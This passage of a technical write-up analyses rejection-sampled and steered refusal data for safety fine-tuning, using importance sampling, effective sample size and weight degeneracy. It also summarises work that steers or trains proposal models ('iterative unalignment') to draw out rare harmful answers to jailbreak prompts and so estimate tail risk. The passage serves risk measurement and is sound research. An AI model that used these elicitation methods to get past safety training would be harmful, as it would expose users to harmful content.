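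A test that uses less compute would be to train on steered answers to only the prompts that survived the all-five rule, since this needs no more unsteered sampling. If Qwen3-8B's safety average stayed near 20%, the choice of prompts would explain most of the baseline's failure, while a drop to about 5% would mean the steered answers were responsible.

### Easy prompts in rejection-sampled reasoning data

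Researchers who train models on mathematics have studied this bias for longer, because they routinely sample solutions and keep the correct ones. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined MetaMathQA, a popular dataset built this way. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most original problems, but 51.1% of those problems had no new solution in the dataset, and the level accounted for only 10.5% of all solutions.

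One study compared two remedies with ordinary rejection sampling, using about 590,000 examples for each method. The equal rule aimed for 40 correct solutions to every problem. The proportional rule set each problem's quota in proportion to its failure rate, up to 192 correct solutions. Both rules needed a cap on draws per problem. Under the equal rule, a cap of 2,048 let over 90% of problems reach their quota, with about 5 million draws in total. The proportional rule needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million draws to do as well.

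For Llama3-8B, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 35.2% with ordinary rejection sampling, 38.7% with equal numbers and 39.7% with the proportional rule. For DeepSeekMath-7B, which had already been trained heavily on mathematics, the gain was only about one point. The proportional rule also slightly lowered scores on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, for all four base models.

In this experiment, one model wrote all the solutions while the mix of problems varied. This is nearly the reverse of the matched comparison above, although Tong and colleagues also adjusted the sampling temperature to get solutions to hard problems. The results suggest that changing the prompt mix alone can change scores by several points. Adding just one solution for each problem that ordinary sampling had missed did little to improve performance on the hard problems, so one accepted refusal per hard prompt may also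 be too few.

The imbalance can persist when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) counted how often each problem entered training over ten rounds on a science benchmark. Hard problems appeared once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the problems in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

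However, favouring the hard problems produced, on average, 9% more solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. These solutions are comparable to unsafe answers that a guard misses. Koh and colleagues dealt with the flawed solutions by mixing in more easy problems while the model was weak, and their method had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks.

A developer can also change the weights without drawing more answers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of averaging the training signal from N draws on a prompt. Dividing the sum over successful draws by N trains the model to raise its success rate. Dividing by the number of successes trains it, as N grows, to raise the logarithm of the success rate, which gives each prompt's accepted answers equal total weight. At finite N, each prompt's total weight is 1 − (1 − α)^N, the same as when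 keeping one answer if any pass. In a maze task, the second method with 4 draws per prompt beat a standard method of the first kind with 128. A developer with a fixed set of filtered answers could do something similar by dividing each answer's weight by the number of accepted answers to its prompt.

Other recent methods vary the number of draws. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) allows 2, 10 or 100 attempts depending on difficulty, and *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with 4 draws for an easier question and 12 for a harder one, instead of 8 each. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the number of draws proportional to 1/√α and multiplies the training signal by another 1/√α. This gives each prompt's accepted answers the same expected total weight. A prompt with α = 0.1 then needs three times as many draws as one with α = 0.9, rather than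 the nine times it would need if the number of draws were proportional to 1/α.

There is less agreement about how many draws to give prompts on which the model almost never succeeds. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) reduces the number of draws towards zero as the acceptance rate approaches zero. *HS-STaR* (2025) uses its extra draws on problems at the boundary of the model's ability. In *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026), allocating draws by the chance that another one would help worked better than giving all the remaining draws to prompts with no success so far. If the sampler is fixed, it makes sense to stop drawing on prompts that almost never succeed. In safety training, though, those may be the prompts on which the developer most needs to fix the model's behavior, which is a good reason to change the sampler.

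*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tries this in mathematics by injecting random embeddings (vectors like those that represent tokens) into the model while it generates solutions. On 32,737 problems that the model had solved at most once in four attempts, the share with at least one correct solution rose from 23.75% to 49.68% with the same number of draws. Training on the new solutions then improved results by 1.66 percentage points over training on the ordinary ones. The paper acknowledges that the two datasets differed in size and composition, so the gain could come from the extra problems, the changed solutions or both.

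*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies difficulty weighting to safety training. It scores each jailbreak prompt by the share of the model's own answers that a panel of three judges labels harmful, and compares training on the hardest half of the prompts with training on a random half. A model trained only on jailbreak prompts learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Two of the training mixtures therefore include an equal number of benign prompts written in the same style, paired with answers in which the model did not refuse.

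## Monte Carlo theorems on mismatched proposals

In the four-answer example, weighting steering B's accepted answers in proportion to 1/w recovered p+. This is importance sampling, a Monte Carlo method (one that estimates quantities from random draws) for studying one distribution with draws from another. Theorems about how many draws importance sampling needs therefore apply to how many answers a developer needs to undo the distortion.

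Suppose a developer wants the average of some score f over p+, such as the share of curt refusals (f is 1 for a curt refusal and 0 otherwise), but has n accepted answers from the steered model. Let ρ(y) = p+(y)/q+(y) be the density ratio. The average of f under p+ equals the average of f × ρ under q+, because q+ cancels. Plain importance sampling estimates it by

(1/n) Σ f(yᵢ) ρ(yᵢ).

Since ρ = m/w, this requires the factor m = α_q/α_p, which a developer who has never sampled from the unsteered model won't know. The self-normalised form needs only weights proportional to ρ, such as cᵢ = 1/w(yᵢ):

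Σ cᵢ f(yᵢ) / Σ cᵢ.

Any constant factor in the weights cancels. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019) note in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* that this estimate converges to the true average as n grows. For small n it is biased because it is a ratio of two random sums.

That bias matters for training data because each prompt may have only a few answers. Under steering B, a curt refusal has weight 1 and any other accepted answer has weight 6. If a prompt has only one accepted answer, that answer's normalised weight is always 1, so weighting changes nothing and 60% of the data are curt refusals. The average weighted share of curt refusals falls to 43% with two accepted answers per prompt and 28% with five, still above the 20% target. Adding more prompts does not reduce this bias, because it recurs in each one.

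Without the normalisation, each accepted answer has the weight 1/w, and the expected weight of a generated answer to a given prompt is the sum of q × (p/q) over S, which is α_p. The answers to each prompt are then in the right proportions, but the dataset gives more weight to easy prompts, as it would with single unsteered draws.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste data. Suppose we have n independent measurements, each with variance σ², and average them with fixed weights cᵢ. The variance of the weighted average is σ² Σcᵢ² / (Σcᵢ)², while an ordinary average of k measurements has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the usual effective sample size:

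k = (Σcᵢ)² / Σcᵢ².

It equals n if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single answer has all the weight.

Dividing the effective sample size by n gives the effective fraction, which is the squared mean of the weights over their mean square. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that for large n this fraction approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the target from the proposal. Under steering B, ρ is 1/3 for curt refusals and 2 for the other accepted answers. Its mean square under q+ is 0.6 × 1/9 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.67, so the effective fraction is 1/1.67 = 0.6. By this measure, 500 accepted steered answers are equivalent to about 300 native ones.

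This χ² is the divergence of p+ from q+, whereas V is the divergence of q+ from p+. Substituting V, which is 1 for steering B, into the formula would give 0.5, the effective fraction for weighting native answers to represent the steered model. The error is much worse for steering C, which eliminates redirections. Substituting V would give an effective fraction of 0.8, but the true fraction is zero.

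### How many draws correction needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about exp(L) draws are necessary and sufficient, where L = KL(target‖proposal). The condition is that the logarithm of the density ratio stays close to its mean, L, for typical draws from the target. If it typically fluctuates by s, then exp(L) multiplied by a few factors of eˢ is enough, and exp(L) divided by a few such factors is too few. For the plain estimate with n = exp(L + t) draws, they bound the average error by

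‖f‖ × (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log ρ > L + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under the target, and P is a probability under the target.

One of the theorems covers targets restricted to an event, and p+ is such a target. The draws then include rejected answers, and the relevant divergence, L, is KL(p+‖proposal). If the proposal is the unsteered model, every accepted answer has the same density ratio, 1/α_p, so in the four-answer example L is log 10 and exp(L) is 10 draws. If the proposal is the model under steering B, L is 0.05 for rejected answers plus 0.33 for the distortion among accepted ones, and exp(L) is about 1.5 draws.

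These numbers indicate only the rough scale of the sample needed, since nobody can estimate anything useful from 1.5 answers. With the unsteered model as the proposal, the bound above guarantees an average error of 10% in the estimated acceptance rate only at 100,000 draws, but ordinary binomial arithmetic shows that 900 are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to find the best error bounds. Comparing the two scales is more informative than either one alone. At this level of distortion, steering and then weighting needs roughly a seventh as many draws as plain rejection sampling, though the developer also has to compute each answer's probability under both models.

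The theorem on the self-normalised estimate shows that with too few draws, n = exp(L − t), every draw has a density ratio below exp(L − t/2) with probability at least 1 − e^(−t/2). If the concentration condition holds, answers with ratios this low make up a small part of the target. The weighted data then consist entirely of answers that the target rarely produces, and reweighting them cannot fix that.

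The estimated number of draws needed also depends on whether we measure the mismatch by KL or by chi-square. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider binomial distributions, which we can think of as using 100 flips of a fair coin to study a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence L is 8.2, so exp(L) is about 3,700 draws, whereas 1 + χ² is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million. The log density ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9, so the theorem gives the number of draws needed only to within a factor of about 50 either way. Even so, the chi-square figure is much too pessimistic if the estimate only has to be close most of the time. It is large because rare draws with huge weights contribute heavily to mean squared error.

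Chi-square gives simple guarantees. For any score between −1 and 1, Agapiou and colleagues bound the bias of the self-normalised estimate by 12(1 + χ²)/n and its mean squared error by 4(1 + χ²)/n. For a share, which runs from 0 to 1, the typical error is at most √((1 + χ²)/n). With 500 accepted answers under steering B, this bound is 5.8 percentage points, while the actual standard error for the share of curt refusals is about 1.5 points.

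Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, studied when importance sampling must fail. A set of n weights that sum to one can differ from equal weights by at most log n in KL divergence and at most n − 1 in chi-square. If the target is farther from the proposal than that, n draws cannot represent it. With fewer than roughly exp(KL) or χ² draws, there is at least an even chance that either the total weight is clearly too high or the estimated average of the density ratio (or its logarithm, in the KL version) is clearly wrong. The result covers only plain importance sampling.

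With the unsteered model as the proposal, χ² is 9 and KL is log 10, so both limits give n = 10. They agree because the density ratio is constant on S. For steering B, the χ² limit gives n = 1.75 and the KL limit gives n = 1.5.

### When the density ratio does not concentrate

Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem leaves a gap between too few draws and enough, and the gap is wide when the log density ratio varies a lot. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, November 2026) closed it. The result covers estimating the probability of an event, such as the acceptance rate, in a sequence of increasingly hard problems. The relative error goes to zero if and only if ρ(Y)/n does, where n is the number of draws, Y is a draw from the target and ρ(Y) is its density ratio. As a rule of thumb, n has to be much larger than the density ratio of nearly every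 answer from the target.

For steered refusals, this requirement can be far stricter than exp(L). In the variant of steering C where redirections make up 0.1% of accepted answers but 20% of p+, KL(p+‖q+) is 0.88, so exp(L) is about 2.4 accepted answers. But the density ratio is 0.8 for refusals and 200 for redirections, so its logarithm is far from concentrated, and the new condition requires n to be well above 200.

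Beh and colleagues also show that in some sequences of problems, the estimate fails to converge even though the expected number of accepted draws grows without limit. If the KL divergence stays bounded, however, the estimate converges for any sample size that grows without limit.

Their main example is the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds a high threshold. For an event of probability p, direct sampling needs far more than 1/p draws. With the best-fitting normal proposal, the KL divergence L approaches 0.42 as the event becomes rarer, so exp(L) is about 1.5 no matter how rare the event is. However, the same proposal has an infinite χ² divergence for rare events because its tails are too thin. Beh and colleagues conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for both methods to work. A small KL divergence therefore makes correction feasible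 but doesn't guarantee that it will be precise.

A second paper, *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, October 2026), studies proposals that reach the right region but fit it badly. It considers rare events in systems with a small amount of random noise, ε. The standard proposal shifts the centre of the distribution to the most likely way for the event to happen. The paper proves that this proposal's relative error for a fixed number of draws still grows like ε^(−1/4) as the noise falls. If the proposal also matches the shape of the event region near that point, the error shrinks like ε^(1/4), at least within a fixed neighbourhood of the point. The KL and variance analyses give the same rates here, unlike in the coin example. Steering a model towards refusal is similar to shifting the centre without matching the shape.

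### Weight degeneracy in long answers

Language-model answers are long, and importance sampling usually deteriorates with length. Naesseth and colleagues describe the usual failure, weight degeneracy. As a sequence gets longer, the largest normalised weight quickly approaches one, so the weighted sample is in effect a single draw. In their illustration with five samples, one had nearly all the weight after six steps.

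This is because the ratios multiply. If we ignore the filter and assume that the ratios of successive tokens are independent, each with a chi-square divergence of 0.01, then 1 + χ² for a whole answer is 1.01 raised to the number of tokens. A divergence of 0.01 is small, about what we get when steering moves a 50–50 choice between two words to 55–45.

| Tokens in the answer | Effective fraction | Answers needed for an effective sample of 100 |
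|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 110 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 270 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 14,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 2.1 million |

The KL measure gives a smaller number of draws, as the coin example shows. Moving a fifty-fifty choice to 55–45 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 per token, so exp(L) for 1,000 tokens is about 150 draws rather than 20,000. The log ratio has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the 150 could be off by a factor of about 24. Under both measures, the number of draws still grows exponentially with the number of tokens.

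*Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (Gabrié, 2026) reviews attempts to use generative models, including autoregressive ones, as proposals in physics and statistics. The same multiplication appears in these methods, which in practice stop working somewhere between a hundred and a few thousand dimensions unless the model fits the target almost perfectly. In one of the reviewed studies, the acceptance rate fell every time the simulated system grew, despite advanced architectures and an extensive search over settings. A token is not equivalent to a dimension in a physical system, so this limit does not transfer directly to text, but it is a reasonable warning about reasoning traces thousands of tokens long.

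Real text departs from the independence assumption in several ways, and some of them help. Agapiou and colleagues stress that the collapse happens because every coordinate contributes a similar mismatch, not because of high dimension itself. If later coordinates contribute less and less, the total mismatch can stay finite however many coordinates there are.

A refusal instruction may well behave like that. It probably has a large effect on the opening words, but once an answer begins "I can't help with that", the two models may continue almost identically. If the chi-square divergence is 0.1 for the opening token and halves every ten tokens, the effective fraction levels off at about 0.23, even for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The divergence is less likely to fade under activation steering if the developer adds the vector at every token.

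In a similar example from the work on rare events, Li, Reimann and colleagues used one test problem with 4,000 random inputs. Their best samplers became more accurate as the event became rarer, down to a probability of about 10⁻²⁰³. The proposal had to be accurate mainly in a few directions of the input space.

Many tokens are also nearly certain under both models and contribute almost nothing to the mismatch. Such tokens seem to be common, given the perplexity of 1.55 that Lee and colleagues report for steered data. A low sampling temperature makes more tokens nearly certain but enlarges the differences between the models at the uncertain ones. At their temperature of 0.6, a shift in a token's probability from 50% to 55% becomes a shift from 50% to about 58%, and the chi-square divergence at that token rises from 0.01 to 0.028. If every token shifted this much, the effective fraction at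 100 tokens would be 0.06 instead of 0.37.

Dependence between tokens can also make the weights vary more than the independent calculation suggests. If steering favours a curt style, each further sentence of explanation lowers an answer's probability under the steered model relative to the unsteered one, so the log ratios accumulate in one direction instead of partly cancelling. When p+ mixes ten-word refusals with page-long ones, the log density ratio is also unlikely to concentrate around a single value, which makes exp(L) an unreliable guide for the same reason it failed with redirections.

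### What effective sample size leaves out

A developer who has computed the weights will naturally judge them by their effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, estimate that thousands of publications have used the formula, and argue that it is hard to defend even as an approximation. The simple derivation above treats the weights as fixed and unrelated to the values they multiply, but neither is true in importance sampling. The fuller derivation, which goes back to a 1992 technical report by Kong, ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimate and makes two further approximations, with no guarantee that the discarded terms are small.

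The formula therefore gives the same number for every question, although the true value depends on what we want to estimate. For 500 accepted answers under steering B, it gives 300. We can use the standard large-sample approximation to find how many native answers would give the same variance, and compare that number with 300.

| Share to be estimated | Native answers of equal value |
|---|---|
| Curt refusals | 750 |
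| Refusals with reasons | 333 |
| Redirections | 261 |

For curt refusals, the steered sample is better than 500 native answers, because steering produces more of them and the weights shrink any sampling error. For redirections, which steering makes scarce, the formula overstates the sample's value. Elvira and colleagues also found errors in both directions. When they estimated the mean of a normal distribution using a proposal with a shifted mean, the formula always overstated the sample's value, by more for larger shifts. When the proposal had the right mean but was too wide, the formula sometimes understated it.

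The formula also never falls below 1, so it cannot show that the variance is infinite. And because it uses only the weights, it does not measure whether the answers differ. If a developer resamples answers in proportion to their weights, the new set has equal weights and an effective sample size of n, even when it is n copies of one answer.

For steered data, the most serious limitation of the computed effective sample size is that it doesn't account for answers that never appear in the sample. In the earlier case, redirections are 20% of the native accepted distribution p+ but only 0.1% of accepted steered answers. The true effective fraction is 0.025, so 500 steered answers are equivalent to about 12 native ones. But there is a 61% chance that the 500 contain no redirections. All 500 answers then have equal weights, and the computed effective sample size is 500. If one redirection appears,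 it drops to 9.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this problem for the estimated variance. For any tolerance, the estimate will probably have fallen below it by some sample size, and that size is the same for every pair of distributions, however badly they match. The size in their proof is astronomically large, so the theorem is mainly of theoretical interest, and they have no proof for self-normalised diagnostics. They suggest monitoring the average share of the largest weight instead, but give a counterexample where both this diagnostic and the effective sample size fail because a single point has half the target's probability and the proposal almost never draws it.

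*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) measured how little the effective sample size formula responds to missing regions. The target had five separate peaks. With one proposal centred on each peak, the effective fraction was 0.794, and with all five proposals on the same peak it was still 0.733. In a second experiment, 50 proposals started on one peak and adapted over 40 rounds. The standard method ended with an effective fraction of 0.618 but had reached only 3.6 of the five peaks on average. A version that moved some proposals elsewhere whenever the fraction fell below 0.5 reached 4.75 peaks and cut the mean squared error from 46.5 to 13.5. Its effective fraction was only 0.459, so choosing by effective sample size would have favoured the less accurate standard method.

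### Training on accepted answers without weights

All of these theorems concern the difficulty of correcting a mismatch between the proposal and the target. The usual pipeline makes no correction. It weights every accepted answer equally, so 500 accepted answers have an effective sample size of 500, but they are drawn from q+ rather than from the target. Equal weights also can't degenerate, however long the answers are.

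Unweighted answers have a bias that does not depend on the amount of data. Under steering B, the share of curt refusals among 500 unweighted answers has a sampling error of 2.2 percentage points and a bias of 40. With 50,000 answers, the sampling error falls to 0.2 points, but the bias is still 40. The error bound for weighted answers, √((1 + χ²)/n), drops below 40 points at about 11 accepted answers to the prompt, so with short answers and moderate steering, weighting needs only a few answers to become more accurate than not weighting.

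For long answers, leaving the bias in place may be the better choice. In the earlier example, steering moves every fifty-fifty choice in a 1,000-token answer to 55–45. With weights, 500 such answers would be equivalent to a handful at best, and a model trained on them would learn little besides those few texts. Without weights, the model learns to make each steered-towards choice 55% of the time instead of 50%, which hardly anyone would notice in a single word. But these shifts add up over a whole answer. The number of steered-towards choices would rise from about 500 to 550, with a standard deviation of only about 16, so a consistent difference in tone or style could be obvious in nearly every answer the trained model gives.

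## Measured importance weights when a modified language model is the proposal

The per-token shifts in those calculations were invented, but several groups have computed the ratios on real models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used an activation-steered copy of each model as the proposal to estimate how often a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. Such answers can be too rare to count directly. The set S here contains the harmful answers, which steering makes more common, but the statistics are the same as for refusals.

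They use the plain importance sampling estimate, which averages p(y)/q(y) over answers sampled from the steered model, counting zero for any answer that a judge model finds harmless. This average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers as long as the steered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Angell and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4) on 313 queries from StrongReject. For each query, they compared estimates from 1,000 weighted draws and 10,000 plain draws, which generally agreed. They estimated that weighting reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of 10 to 20. When the probability of a harmful answer was about 10⁻⁴, they found that 500 weighted draws were enough, whereas 500 plain draws would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

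The saving is a ratio of the sample budgets compared, so the real gain could be larger. The plain draws also supplied the reference values, and 10,000 draws are not many for events this rare. A query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a hit in 10,000 draws, and if it does, the reference value is at least ten times too high. The comparison excluded queries without a hit. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of queries had one, so the agreement for that model is based on about 56 queries. The smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query to Phi-4, have no reference values to check them against.

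### Keeping the proposal close to the original

Stronger steering produces the event more often but moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the weights more variable. Angell and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing 500-draw estimates at several steering strengths with the 10,000-draw reference. For every model, a proposal they had tuned for the purpose gave a lower error than steering alone at every strength they tried.

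They tuned the proposal on a tenth of the queries by searching for the settings that minimise KL(p+‖q), then used that one proposal for all the queries. As shown earlier, this divergence equals KL(p+‖q+) − log α_q, so the search penalises both a low hit rate and distortion among the hits, but it doesn't directly minimise the variance.

The search covered two ways of pulling the steered model back towards the original, as well as the steering strength. The first mixes the two models at every token. If β is the original model's share, the next token comes from

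(1 − β) × steered distribution + β × original distribution.

This ensures that every answer the original model can give remains possible, which would have preserved the redirections that steering C eliminated. But the guarantee is weak for long answers. Each token has at least β times its original probability, so p/q for an answer of T tokens can be as large as β^(−T). With β = 0.5, that is about 1,000 for ten tokens and 10¹⁵⁰ for 500. Choosing between the two models once per answer, instead of at every token, would cap the ratio at 2.

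The second way is to have the steered model write only the first t tokens and the original model write the rest. After the switch, the proposal and the target give each token the same probability, so those factors cancel and the ratio depends only on the first t tokens. In the earlier example with a chi-square divergence of 0.01 per token, steering all 1,000 tokens of an answer left an effective fraction of 0.00005. Steering only the first ten would leave 0.91, regardless of the answer's length.

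Early steering can also distort only the mix of openings. Given the same opening, the accepted continuations follow exactly the distribution that the original model would have produced after filtering. However, the original model may return to its usual behaviour once the steering stops, which lowers the hit rate.

### Under-coverage and events as rare as one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call under-coverage the main danger. A proposal can produce the event often but still give some versions of it far too little probability, so those versions have enormous weights when they are sampled. Their ideal proposal amplifies every version by the same factor, which is the condition under which filtering removes the bias from steering.

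They also split the variance of the estimate into its two causes. For n draws, in the notation used here, the variance divided by the square of the true probability is

(1/n) × [(1 − α_q)/α_q + χ²(p+‖q+)/α_q].

The first term measures how often the proposal misses the event, and the second measures how unevenly the proposal covers it. In the four-answer example, suppose a developer wants to estimate the unsteered acceptance rate of 0.1. Steering A and steering B both have an acceptance rate of 0.95. Under steering A, the second term is zero, and one weighted draw gives as much precision as 171 plain draws. Under steering B, χ²(p+‖q+) is 0.67, and one weighted draw gives only as much precision as 12 plain draws.

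Iterative Unalignment trains the proposal instead of steering it with a fixed vector. Its objective rewards a signal that tends to rise with the event's probability and subtracts λ times a penalty for departing from the original model. Yang and colleagues use KL(q‖p) as the penalty, computed over the whole vocabulary at each step, because a batch from q can estimate it reliably. χ²(p+‖q+) would be the obvious choice, but its largest contributions come from answers that the proposal hardly ever gives. A finite batch usually misses them, so the estimate is most misleading when coverage is worst.

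The algorithm adjusts λ using the effective sample size. At each training step, it computes the effective sample size as a fraction of the batch, raises λ if the fraction is below a target, and lowers λ if it is above. Once at least 10% of the batch hits the event, the algorithm computes this fraction from the hits alone. The fraction then estimates 1/(1 + χ²(p+‖q+)), which does not depend on how much the proposal amplifies the event overall. Training with a fixed λ failed when λ was too small, because the proposal collapsed onto a few versions of the event, and when λ was too large, because the event stayed too rare. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback cannot certify coverage, because effective sample size does not account for versions of the event that never appear.

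Most of their tests ask whether a particular token appears somewhere in a short continuation. This event is artificial, but its probability can be estimated precisely for use as a reference value. At each step of an ordinary draw, one can record the model's probability of producing the token for the first time. The sum of these probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the token never appears in the draw. For the rarest events in 50-token texts, the reference values had a relative standard error of 0.74%.

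About 1,100 weighted draws from GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, for 50-token texts and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling needed about 92 million draws. For 60 events with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ down to 10⁻⁹, 128 draws gave a typical 95th-percentile error of a factor of 15. For ten-token texts, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) needed about 1,400 draws, compared with about 350 for GPT-2.

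Training each proposal took 38,400 draws. Even with those draws included, the median saving in compute for the rarest events was 5,670-fold. For an event with a probability of 0.0026, the method needed 12 times fewer draws for the estimate but about 60 times more compute overall, counting training.

The method needed more draws for events that can happen in many ways. Yang and colleagues looked for ten-token texts containing the words "the", "was" and "connect". Requiring that order gave a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, and the method needed 1,152 draws. Allowing any order tripled the probability but raised the number of draws to 4,096, because the proposal then had to cover several orderings. A proposal for acceptable refusals would have to cover far more variations.

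Another comparison, relevant to activation steering, tested a version of the method that could change the model only by adding a single trained vector, the same one at every layer and token. This version lost its advantage sooner as the accuracy requirement tightened. Even though the vector was trained to preserve proportions, it had trouble doing so. The usual refusal direction is computed by averaging activations and isn't trained to preserve proportions.

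Mean squared error can make a failing proposal look good. If a proposal misses most of an event, nearly all its estimates are too low, and an underestimate can't be off by more than 100%. For one token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were the worst in the comparison, but the measured improvement in mean squared error was the largest.

### From a probability to a training set

A developer could use the same ratios to estimate the unsteered acceptance rate from steered refusals. Building a training set from those refusals is more demanding, because they can be heavily distorted even when steering greatly reduces the sampling needed to estimate a rare event's probability.

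If an event has a probability of 0.001 and the proposal produces it half the time, a weighted draw would be worth about 1,000 plain ones without distortion. If it is worth only 20, the variance formula implies that 1 + χ²(p+‖q+) is about 25, so the effective fraction of the hits is 4%, and 500 hits would be equivalent to about 20 draws from p+. That is still much better than plain sampling, which yields one hit in a thousand draws. But with an unsteered acceptance rate of 0.1, the same distortion would make weighted steered draws about three times worse than plain sampling, even if the guard accepted 95% of them.

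Correcting a dataset also requires more precision than assessing risk. Knowing a failure rate to within a factor of ten is useful in a risk assessment, but a dataset in which redirections might be anywhere from 2% to 20% of refusals would not be much of a correction.

The measurements also don't cover long safety reasoning. Angell and colleagues used non-reasoning models and single-turn queries, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens. Weights measured on one prompt may not apply to another. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each query 25 times, the estimated probabilities often shifted by several orders of magnitude. A developer would probably have to compute the ratios for each prompt.

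### Masking tokens to guarantee acceptance

Grammar-constrained decoding can make every answer from a language model acceptable and still distort the distribution of accepted answers. Suppose a developer needs valid JSON, a common data format. At each step, a parser lists the tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the rest and samples. If the parser allows only tokens that can still lead to valid JSON, every finished text is valid.

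Let Z_t be the total probability that the model gave to the legal tokens at step t. Rescaling divides the chosen token's probability by Z_t, so for a complete text of T tokens

w(y) = 1 / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Masking leaves the accepted distribution unchanged only if this product is the same for every valid text.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example in which masking distorts the probabilities of valid strings. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The grammar allows anything after an initial 1 but only zeros after an initial 0, which leaves 17 valid strings. Each should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the decoder then forces the other four to be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. This makes V about 3.5.

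Weighting the masked strings by the product of the Z_t, which is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for the others, restores the right proportions. But the effective fraction is only 0.56, so 100 masked strings are equivalent to 56 unweighted samples from the target. Plain rejection sampling would have kept 53 of 100 unmasked strings without needing weights, so correcting for the distortion removes nearly all of the apparent gain in acceptance.

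Park and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), they showed that the correct next-token probabilities depend on the "expected future grammaticality" of each beginning, the chance that the unconstrained model would complete it validly. In the binary example, this chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Multiplying each first digit's probability by this chance and rescaling gives 0 its correct probability of 1/17. For a real grammar, nobody can compute these chances exactly. Their algorithm starts from overestimates and lowers them as sampling uncovers invalid beginnings, so it approaches the right distribution only over many samples. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends their observation to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by drafting candidate tokens first and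 checking them afterwards.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* corrects the distortion with weights and reduces the computation needed to obtain them. Computing Z_t exactly requires checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. A simpler approach draws tokens from the model until one is legal, keeps it, and continues until it has drawn L more legal tokens. If n illegal tokens were drawn in total, L/(n + L) is an unbiased estimate of Z_t. The paper's adaptive version never draws the same illegal token twice and typically checks only two or three tokens per step. The estimates are then used as weights in sequential Monte Carlo, which builds several texts in parallel, drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones.

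With five texts in parallel, accuracy rose from 78.1% under uncorrected masking to 90.3% on a JSON task, and from 18.0% to 52.8% on writing formal goals for a planning problem. In both tasks, uncorrected decoding could reach dead ends, so part of the gain may come from discarding failed texts rather than restoring proportions. Accuracy did not improve on molecule design or pattern matching, where the checker accepts only beginnings that have a valid completion. This doesn't show that there was no distortion, since the binary grammar also accepts only such beginnings.

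A guard that judges finished answers cannot mask tokens in this way, but forcing every answer to open with the same words of refusal would have a similar effect. Nearly every answer would pass, and the data would contain no refusals that open differently.

### Sequence-level weights in reinforcement learning

The best measurements of how the weights depend on length come from reinforcement learning of reasoning models. To save time, training systems often generate answers with a slightly older copy of the model and use them to update the current one. The current model is the target and the older copy is the proposal. The weight for an answer is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy.

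Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, recorded this ratio for 217,454 answers to mathematics problems. The standard deviation of its logarithm was about 0.0304 × √T for an answer of T tokens. The logarithm's distribution was close to normal, with slightly heavier tails. If it were exactly normal with standard deviation s, the effective fraction would be e^(−s²), which gives the following figures.

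| Tokens in the answer | Standard deviation of the log ratio | Effective fraction | Answers needed for an effective sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.0001 | 1 million |

The last two rows are only a rough guide. A ratio of this kind must average 1 over draws from the older copy. If the log ratio were normal with a standard deviation of 3, its mean would have to be about −4.6, but Mao and colleagues found means close to zero. So the normal curve must be wrong somewhere in the upper tail, where the largest weights are.

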